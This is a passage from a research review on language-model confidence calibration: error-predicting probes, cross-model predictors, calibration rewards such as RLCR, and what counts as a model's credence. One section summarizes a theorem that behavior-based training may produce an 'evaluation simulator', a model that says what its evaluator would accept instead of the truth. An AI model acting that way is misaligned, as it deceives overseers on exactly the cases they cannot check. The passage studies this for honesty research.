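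Deeper probes did better, averaging 0.88 on the factual sets at their best depth, compared with 0.81 for the word counts. But the audit included only combinations in which the probe beat the word counts at some depth, which partly guaranteed that lead. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the word counts scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and even the earliest informative probe beat them in all four models.

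The audit's probes predicted disagreement among sampled answers, not correctness, so the word-count result shows how well a question's wording predicts a proxy for credence. Such predictability limits what the credence can add, but the credence can still add a good deal. In the thousand questions, topic predicts whether the credence is high or low with an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as the word counts' average, yet ignoring the credence still raises the Brier loss by 0.0256.

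### One model predicting another

Beating word counts is a weak test, because a large language model can use much more of a question than which words it contains. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used other language models as the outside predictors. They graded the answers that Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B gave to questions from MMLU. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict its own success, and did the same for the other model's. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in another it also saw the answer. The table gives the results on about 3,500 test questions.

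| Model predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The two accuracies are weak evidence for this, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right and always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate. The two AUROCs are also nearly equal, and they are better evidence because a constant prediction would score 0.5.

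Qwen is the stronger model, though, and may be a better predictor generally. We can roughly cancel this out by averaging each model's lead over the other in predicting itself. From the question alone, Qwen leads by 0.031 in predicting Qwen, while Llama trails by 0.006 in predicting Llama, so the average advantage for self-prediction is 0.0125. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All three figures are positive, but they are too small to distinguish clearly from sampling noise.

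When the predictors also see the answer, the average becomes negative, at −0.0165 for the two large models and −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's success in predicting Llama to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly. Another possible reason is that a model checking its own wrong answer often still has the misconception that produced it. In a further test without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best of five predictors for each of five models, and it did worst when predicting itself.

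If predicting errors is mostly a general skill, a predictor should benefit from seeing many models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, and eight other copies on one model's record each. On MMLU, the combined predictor did better for all eight models. Its AUROC averaged 0.866, against 0.825 for the single-record copies, and its accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher. Qwen3-8B was one of the eight models, and the combined predictor predicted its errors better (0.867) than the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record did (0.835).

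Part of the improvement may come from having more data, since the combined record contained about eight times as many graded answers. For Llama3.1-8B, letting both predictors train for as long as they kept improving narrowed the gap in AUROC from 0.033 to 0.018. But much of what the combined predictor learned wasn't specific to any model. In a version that saw the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the input lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The combined predictor also predicted the errors of Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight models, better than a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

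The skill carried over only partly to new questions. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU separated right answers from wrong ones just as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports that a smaller outside model matched or outperformed a probe on the writing model's own activations at finding the point where the text becomes false. This held for only some of the decoding methods tested.

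### Questions on which two models differ

Outside predictors may do well because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a peer model answers the thousand questions too. Both models are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, only the original model is right on 100, and only the peer is right on 100. An observer who knew which questions the peer got right, but nothing specific about the original model, could predict whether the original was right with 80% accuracy by assuming that the two models' results matched.

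In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this agreement can hide privileged self-knowledge. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained a probe on its own activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer, and compared it with the best probe trained on another model's activations.

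On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not clearly predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were better than the others' at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so they may just represent the questions better. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

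Ashuach and colleagues then restricted the test to questions that exactly one of the two models got right, but they still trained the probes on the full training data. Each model is right on these questions exactly when the other is wrong, so in the example, the observer who knows only about the peer could reverse every prediction and be right on all 200. An outside probe retrained on such questions could learn the same reversal and appear to contain a lot of information about the original model.

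On this subset, own-state probes did better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but not in mathematics. The reported gain of about 5% means that own-state probes closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, which is only about 0.02 in AUROC itself. The table gives the difference in AUROC between own-state and outside probes in a rerun that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are factual question sets, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

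| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, one model right | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, one model right | MATH, one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

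The gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were statistically significant for all four models. On Mintaka, the third factual set, only Llama's was.

The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15 onwards. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects whether the model retrieves the particular fact from memory, which differs from model to model. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which another model can assess just as well. The layer pattern also fits the word-count result, since probes on early layers would pick up little beyond the wording of the question.

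These gains are evidence of some model-specific information, but they don't measure how much that information would add on ordinary questions. Leaving the probes unchanged also puts an outside probe at a disadvantage, because it has learned from the full data that signs of the peer's success are also signs of the original model's success. On this subset, the peer's success always means the original model's failure. The observer in the example is 80% accurate overall but wrong on all 200 of these questions.

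The figures for Gemma on TriviaQA imply that the best outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 on this subset and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. So Gemma's activations barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones there, and its own probe scored higher because the outside probe did no better than guessing.

Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that own-state probes might only do better because they handle harder questions better. They reply that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe similarly, whereas the outside probes got much worse. The reversal could also cause that drop, but only if the peer's activations predict the peer's own successes better than they predict the original model's, so the result still points to information specific to each model. Its practical value is less clear. A tester can identify this subset only after grading both models' answers, and a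 Brier loss averages over all the questions, where most of the models gained nothing.

### Adding internal states to the outside evidence

Even if a predictor based on the model's internal state only ties with one based on outside evidence, the internal state may still add information. In the earlier example, topic and credence were each useless alone, so predictors based on either one would tie, but a predictor using both did better. A tester therefore has to add the credence to the outside evidence and see whether the predictions improve, as with a new medical marker.

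Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested whether activations improve error prediction on cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined the question, the answer, token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and surface features such as length. On multiple-choice questions, adding a score from the activations raised the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.850 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.769 to 0.808 for Llama-3.1-8B.

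In a second task, the models had to recall the catalogue codes of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. A probe on Qwen's activations alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.944. Adding the activations to the baseline raised its AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991, which shows that a very accurate probe can still add almost nothing to a baseline.

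The baseline in this study includes token probabilities and agreement among answers, which are themselves proxies for credence, so it isn't purely outside evidence. The gains therefore measure what activations add beyond both the text and these proxies. When Li and colleagues removed the proxies from the baseline, the activations added more, as we would expect if activations and proxies carry some of the same information. The study measured only AUROC, so it doesn't show how much activations would improve the Brier loss of a calibrated report.

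A small gain can also mean that the probe reads the activations poorly. On the multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues' standard linear probe added 0.029 to Qwen's AUROC. A small neural network reading the same activations added less than 0.005, and the interval for that gain included zero. A tester who had tried only the neural network might have concluded that the activations held no additional useful information. Xiao and colleagues' near-tie is open to the same doubt, since fine-tuning may not have trained Llama to use all the information in its internal state.

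Information in the activations may also be available from outside evidence, such as the text the model writes. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning separated right from wrong attempts at the same question. But a separate language model, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text of those tokens, did about as well.

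Even if a model's activations predicted its errors better than outside evidence did, its stated confidence might not depend on them, and only an intervention could show whether it does. Xiao and colleagues asked Llama3-70B whether its answers were correct. Before fine-tuning, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.584. After fine-tuning on its own record of right and wrong answers, this rose to 0.788. Llama could therefore learn to express a lot that its earlier reports had left out, although some of the improvement may come from learning which subjects it is bad at.

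## Whether training reaches the best-scoring report

Training can improve a model's stated confidence. After Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B on its own record of right and wrong answers, its reports distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better. A strictly proper score has a single best report for any given evidence, but training may not reach that report, and the one it does reach may not depend on the model's internal credence.

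### Elicitation and selection

Two arguments for using proper scores are easy to confuse. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trace the first, which is about elicitation, to work by Brier and by Leonard Savage, who asked what reward would lead a forecaster to state their actual credence. The argument assumes that the forecaster already has a credence, understands the scoring rule, and uses that credence to work out each report's expected score. It also assumes that they want the best possible score and have no other stake in the report. If the rule is strictly proper, the forecaster does best to report their credence, however inaccurate it may be.

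The second argument is about selection. During training, a model produces varying reports, a program scores them against outcomes, and each update makes the better-scoring reports more likely in similar circumstances. If this continues until no change would improve the average score, the reports will match how often the answers are right in each kind of circumstance the model's reporting process can distinguish. This argument doesn't assume that the model has a credence or wants a high score.

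The elicitation argument doesn't carry over to training because the forecaster's credence no longer determines the expected score. The earlier model had a credence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%. Reporting 0.9 gives the best expected score according to its own credence, but reporting 0.7 scores best on the actual outcomes, and training updates push the report toward 0.7. The model's credence might also fall to 0.7, or only its report might change, and the score would be the same either way.

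A model might learn to aim for a high score and to consult its beliefs when choosing what to report. The elicitation argument would then apply, but only when the model expected someone to score the report. Friedl and colleagues compare this with a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders reveal what the object is worth to them because the auctioneer will actually give the winner the object. A user who asks a model a question usually offers no reward, so training has to produce honest behavior that persists without one.

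### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss from this reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses

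reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is the outcome and c the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 earns −0.01.

In each round, the model makes several attempts at a question. Each attempt contains reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a numerical confidence. A program checks the answer and computes the reward. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question and adjusts the network to make above-average attempts more likely. The model's only feedback on its confidence comes from the scores of the numbers it happened to produce. The algorithm doesn't measure the model's credence or supply the number it should have given.

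If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

For a fixed answer, the expected reward is highest when c equals p. It is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by also choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

The second result fails for some other proper scores. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier loss, the expected reward at the best confidence would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given a confidence of 0. A model would therefore get a higher expected reward from a deliberate error than from any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

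*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem by training only the confidence. The model answers first, and that answer stays fixed while the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers scale this number to a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the model earns ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The slope of the expected reward is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only when c equals p. The researchers move reports of 0 and 1 slightly inwards because a wrong answer given with complete certainty would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

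With only eleven possible reports, the model usually can't state p exactly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, the optimal report is either the available value just below p or the one just above it, though not necessarily the nearer of the two. For example, if the adjustment turned a report of 1 into 0.999, a model would do better to say 10 than 9 only if its answer had more than a 97.8% chance of being right.

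These proofs show which report has the highest expected reward, but not that training reaches it. The abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* makes the stronger claim that the reward "yields models" with accurate and well-calibrated predictions.

The proofs also take p as given. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a finished answer is either right or wrong, so p must describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define p as the likelihood of a right answer given the model's "internal knowledge state". Under that definition, the best-scoring report uses everything in the internal state that bears on correctness. But the same proof works for a policy that sees only the topic, with p as the accuracy for that topic, so it doesn't show what information a trained model's reports will use. Even when p depends on the internal state,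 it is the accuracy of the answers given in that state, and an overconfident model's credence is higher than that accuracy.

A model can earn a good deal of reward before it distinguishes between its answers. Suppose the model with the thousand questions starts by reporting 0.95 for every answer, and its answers don't change during training.

| Report | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|
| 0.95 on every question | 0.428 |
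| 0.7 on every question | 0.490 |
| 0.82 for history, 0.58 for chemistry | 0.504 |
| Credence, 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.530 |

About three-fifths of the possible improvement comes from lowering every report to 0.7. Using the credence instead of the topic adds only another 0.026.

Damani and colleagues also found much better calibration but a smaller improvement in refinement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time, so a constant report of 62.1% would have had a Brier loss of 0.235. The model's loss was 0.21, only about a tenth lower.

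A separate classifier did nearly as well, with a Brier loss of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.66. Its inputs were the questions and the written solutions of the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but not that model's activations. Whether a paragraph is missing can be determined from the prompt, so the classifier and the RLCR model could both have learned to lower their confidence when one was. RLCR's results therefore don't show that its reports depend on the model's credence.

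### Reports that start out concentrated

A model can learn from a report only if it sometimes produces that report. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a reported confidence below 0.5. Most reports took one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

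Wang and colleagues prove that this concentration slows learning. Suppose that, in a given internal state, the model chooses confidence value i with probability πᵢ. Training changes these probabilities through adjustable quantities called logits, written ηᵢ. If uᵢ is the expected reward for value i and J is the average expected reward over all the values, then

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The left side is the gradient, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the logit. It is proportional to πᵢ, so training only weakly reinforces a report the model rarely produces, even a very good one. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute sizes of the gradients for all the values sum to at most 2ε.

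For example, suppose a model's answers in some state are right half the time, but it reports 0.95 in 98% of attempts and 0.5 in the other 2%. Reporting 0.5 gives an expected Brier loss 0.2025 lower than reporting 0.95. The gradient for 0.5 is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2025, or about 0.004. If the model used the two reports equally often, the gradient would be 0.051, nearly thirteen times larger. In a group of eight attempts from that state, 0.5 has an 85% chance of never appearing.

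A small gradient slows learning but doesn't change which report scores best. The proof covers one internal state at a time, whereas an update in a real network affects many states at once. The proof also treats the scaling of rewards as fixed, but the training algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group, which can enlarge small differences.

Training results fit the theory. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Across RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, and AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had shifted probability among a few common confidence values without getting better at identifying wrong answers.

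Tests on separate benchmarks were more favorable to RLCR, although on some of them it still improved discrimination little or not at all. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model. On MinervaMath, ECE fell from 0.477 to 0.231 but AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.616, while on problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.941.

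To broaden the range of reports, Wang and colleagues added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 attempts at each question and set each attempt's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the attempt's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 70% of attempts at a question succeed, a right attempt gets a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. For wrong attempts, they trained only the confidence, so the model wouldn't learn the faulty reasoning.

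These targets deliberately differ from the best-scoring reports. In the Olympics example, where "Stockholm" appears in 70% of attempts, the best reports after answering are 1 for "Stockholm" and 0 for "London". The targets are 0.85 and 0.35, because each averages the best report with 0.7, which is the same for every answer to the question. The supervised stage therefore teaches the model partly to report a question's difficulty, and the later reinforcement learning has to correct the difference.

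The table shows averages over the eight mathematics benchmarks and over eight general benchmarks unlike the training data.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, math | AUROC, math | Brier, math | ECE, general | AUROC, general | Brier, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
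| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

Using both stages gave the best average on every measure. The reward had not changed, so RLCR alone must have fallen short of the best reports the model could learn. The supervised stage alone lowered AUROC on the general benchmarks from 0.657 to 0.612.

On DROP, a reading test, a related method called DCPO left Qwen3-8B with an ECE of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.593. The model was right 83.5% of the time, and its reports clustered near that figure. Its Brier loss was 0.133, barely better than the 0.138 of a constant report. Adding the supervised stage made the reports better at ranking answers, raising AUROC to 0.759, but worse as probabilities. ECE rose to 0.136 and Brier loss to 0.165, which is higher than the 0.157 a constant report would have had at the new model's accuracy.

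### Sharpening a signal already present

Other experiments suggest that models start with information about their errors that they don't report. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, an untrained Llama-3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.586, while agreement among its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.821. Training could improve the reports a great deal just by getting the model to state the confidence that this agreement implies.

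Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that calibration training sharpens an existing signal. For stated confidence c, they rewarded a Llama model with 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and Brier loss from 0.504 to 0.166, with accuracy almost unchanged at 36%. The final Brier loss was over a quarter lower than the 0.230 the model would have had by always reporting 36% confidence.

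After training, the model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, so the model hadn't simply lowered every number. Before training, its average confidence was only 0.09 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Afterwards, the difference was between 0.16 and 0.36 in each of five question sets. The correlation between its confidence on a question and how often it answered that question correctly rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

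Like Wang and colleagues' models, this one started with concentrated reports. Before training, 89% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.7, and afterwards only 4% did. Training can therefore overcome a concentrated start, at least for this model on factual questions. The trained model still used only about seven different confidence values, but a few values are enough if the model gives each one to the appropriate answers, and the credence report in the thousand questions needs only two.

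Guo and colleagues compared the model's internals before and after training. Its token predictions changed most at the confidence digits, but the geometry of its hidden states there hardly changed. This suggests that training mainly altered how the model turns existing information into a number, though similar geometry doesn't prove that the same information now determines the report. When the researchers replaced hidden states at the confidence digit, it had almost no effect, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning had more. They think this indicates that the model builds up its confidence throughout its reasoning, but call the evidence suggestive.

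They also offer a mathematical model in which an update multiplies the probability of each complete output by exp(ηr), where r is its reward and η the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Such an update can make an output more or less likely, but only if the output already has some probability. This limit follows from the simplified model and isn't a finding about the trained network. It also rules out very little, since a language model normally gives every number at least a tiny probability.

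The signal that training sharpened may not be the model's credence. Hidden states also encode a question's subject and wording, which can predict errors. The improvement within each question set shows that the model learned more than which sets were hard, but it could still have learned which topics were hard.

Training also did not reach the best-scoring reports. On TriviaQA, the trained model's average confidence was about 0.48, but the model was right 68% of the time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, its average confidence was about 0.44, but it was right only 28% of the time. Raising every report on TriviaQA and lowering every report on 2WikiMultihopQA would have improved the Brier loss, even without more information about individual answers.

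### What feedback on behavior can guarantee

Even ideal training, which always finds a best-scoring policy, might not produce an honest model. Friedl and colleagues study this problem for factual assertions. They represent the world as variables with causal links between them, and each question is about the value of one variable. An answer is honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. Developers can base rewards only on variables they can observe, which don't include the model's beliefs.

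In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Every label in the training data is right. The model can earn the full reward by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These two policies give the same answers throughout training but different answers about code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a model that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator.

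Their impossibility theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and that the training procedure might produce any model that performs optimally in training. The procedure may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof constructs one goal that rewards true answers and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both goals have the same best policies in training, so no reward the developers give can distinguish them.

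The theorem depends heavily on the indifference assumption. Real training favors some policies over others, for instance because they are easier to learn from the network's starting point, and it might favor honest ones. The theorem does not give a probability that training will produce an honest or a dishonest agent. The indifference assumption is missing from the abstract's claim that no strategy based only on behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty, but it appears in the conclusion. The framework also assumes that the developers and the model use the same set of variables, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes.

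The theorem doesn't directly apply to stated confidence, because Friedl and colleagues exclude reports of credences and discuss proper scoring rules as a separate problem. But the central step of the proof, that training can't separate goals with the same best policies, holds whether the answers are facts or probabilities. If outside evidence and credence lead to the same best report on every training question, the reward can't determine which one the model will use. This can happen even if the outcome labels are right both in training and in use.

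Confidence is easier to train in one respect. The best policy that uses the credence and the best policy that ignores it get the same score only if the credence adds nothing to the outside evidence. If it does add something, the impossibility argument doesn't apply to the choice between these two policies.

An honest report of the model's credence gets the best score only if that credence equals the accuracy given all the evidence the policy uses. Otherwise, ideal training would eliminate the honest report unless the credence changed. The theorem doesn't rule out rewarding agreement with an internal signal instead, but developers would first have to decide which signal is the credence.

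### Policies that tie in training and then diverge

Two policies can give the same reports in training and different ones later. In a version of the thousand questions, suppose that during training the model has a credence of 0.9 in every history answer and 0.5 in every chemistry answer, and that both credences are calibrated. One policy reports 0.9 for history and 0.5 for chemistry, and the other reports the credence. They give the same number on every training question, so they earn the same reward and no update can favor one over the other.

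The model then gets new questions, in which the history is obscure and the chemistry is familiar. Its credence is still calibrated, but is now 0.5 for history and 0.9 for chemistry. The topic policy keeps reporting 0.9 for history and 0.5 for chemistry, so its Brier loss rises to 0.33, which is worse than the loss from reporting 0.7 every time. The credence policy reports the new credences, so its loss stays at 0.17.

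The ranking would reverse, with the topic policy doing better, if accuracy in each topic stayed as it was in training but the model's credence rose to 0.9 on everything. This could happen if further training made the model more confident without making it more accurate.

| Questions | Topic policy | Credence policy | 0.7 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Obscure history, familiar chemistry | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
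| Credence of 0.9 on everything | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Developers can break the tie by including training questions on which topic and credence disagree, but a few such questions have little effect. If 1% of history answers had low credence and 1% of chemistry answers had high credence, using the credence instead of the topic would raise the average reward by only 0.0016. Training might not pick up such a small difference, especially if the topic is easier to learn from.

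Trained models become less reliable under new conditions. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but an average of 0.21 on six other question sets. Wang and colleagues' RLCR model was 39 percentage points less accurate on the mathematics benchmark MinervaMath than on another, MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Neither result shows which kind of policy the models had learned, because either kind could produce the same overconfidence. Their reports may have relied on features of the question that no longer predicted accuracy, as the topic policy did with obscure history, or they may have followed an internal credence that was too high on the new questions.

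## Which internal quantity counts as the model's credence

To find out why a trained model is overconfident on new questions, a tester has to measure its internal credence. The usual proxies for credence can give very different numbers for the same answer.

Suppose a model writes out some reasoning before it answers the Olympics question, and concludes "Stockholm" in 70% of attempts and "London" in the rest. By the end of its reasoning it has nearly settled on a city, so it gives the final word a probability of 0.99 in either case. If the model then states 70% confidence in "Stockholm", its report matches the share of attempts that gave that answer but is far below the token probability. A report of 99% would match the token probability instead. We can't determine whether the model's reports track its credence until we decide which of these numbers, if either, is the credence.

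### What each stand-in measures

A token's probability is how strongly the model favors that token at a given point in the text, based on everything it has written so far. In the example, the 0.99 for "Stockholm" leaves out the uncertainty the model resolved while reasoning.

Agreement among repeated answers estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer again. That likelihood depends on the sampling temperature, so a tester can change the agreement without changing the model. For example, suppose the model answers in one word, and the probabilities of "Stockholm" and "London" are 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. They become 84% and 16% at 0.5, and 60% and 40% at 2.

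A probe estimates whatever its designers trained it to predict. The probe Ghosh and colleagues used predicted disagreement among sampled answers, so it estimated another stand-in for the model's credence. A probe trained on correctness instead estimates accuracy, and may do so from the topic of the question.

Outcomes can influence token probabilities too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities with a temperature of 4.1, which gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 separate questions. With two possible answers, this rescaling turns a probability of 99% into 75%. A calibrated token probability therefore depends partly on the model's record of right and wrong answers on those questions, not only on its state when it answered.

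In their October 2026 audit, Ghosh and colleagues found that verbal confidence was nearly unrelated to both agreement and the probe, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086. When they calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set, the pooled correlation between verbal confidence and the probe rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Two signals that are both higher on easy question sets will correlate in the pooled data, even if they barely correlate within any one set.

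*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found a similar contrast between stated confidence and token probabilities. Their averages for each combination of task, model and prompt had a correlation of 0.48, but across individual questions the correlation averaged only 0.135. This is partly because many models stated nearly the same confidence every time, which limits how strongly it can correlate with token probabilities.

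### Whether there is a credence to measure

A weak correlation between two proxies for credence doesn't show which is the better measure, or that the model has a credence at all. Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about these questions in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers say they want honest models, and they warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning would be pointless if the researchers only wanted useful probabilities.

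Keeling and Street claim that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state of the kind people have, which combines with an agent's goals to cause its behavior. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, which is some evidence for such states. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also succeed if the activations encoded something like desires, as long as the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth.

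Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. A single stated confidence is a random draw from several that the model might have given. How often a model's sampled answers agree depends on the temperature and the sampling method. Keeling and Street suggest removing this distortion by sampling from the full set of possible tokens at the temperature used in training, usually 1. They argue that even then, nobody has explained why the frequencies of a model's answers should reveal its credences.

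Token probabilities are also hard to use as credences because they apply to words rather than propositions. A tester might ask whether Stockholm hosted the Games and take the probability of "Yes" as the credence. But the model could also say "yes" or "absolutely", so the tester would have to add the probabilities of all these answers. Some probability goes to irrelevant words, so the tester might then divide by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. This still omits "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. The probabilities also change when the tester rephrases the question.

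These objections are strongest against the claim that a proxy is the credence itself. A distorted proxy can still carry information about the credence, and that may be enough to test whether the model's reports rise and fall with it. But to decide whether a stated 70% is honest, the tester also needs the proxy to give the credence's correct value.

### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a representation inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the standard ways of measuring a person's credences, such as bets or payments under a scoring rule, assume someone who can receive the money and wants it.

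To meet the accuracy criterion, a candidate should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared candidates in four models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Calibrated token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, while verbal confidence on a ten-level scale had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. Token probabilities lost this advantage in models that reasoned first, where verbal confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

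This test differs slightly from the one Herrmann and Levinstein describe, because the questions were hard and the models often got them wrong. A poor AUROC on obscure facts could mean that the stand-in fails to measure the model's credence, or that the credence itself is poorly informed. If testers always chose the more accurate candidate, they could never discover that a model's credences were bad.

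A candidate should be coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability and gives the same reading when the tester rephrases a claim. For example, the claim that either Stockholm or London hosted the 1912 Games can't be less probable than the claim that Stockholm did. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, ICML 2026) introduced a benchmark for such conditions. Models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

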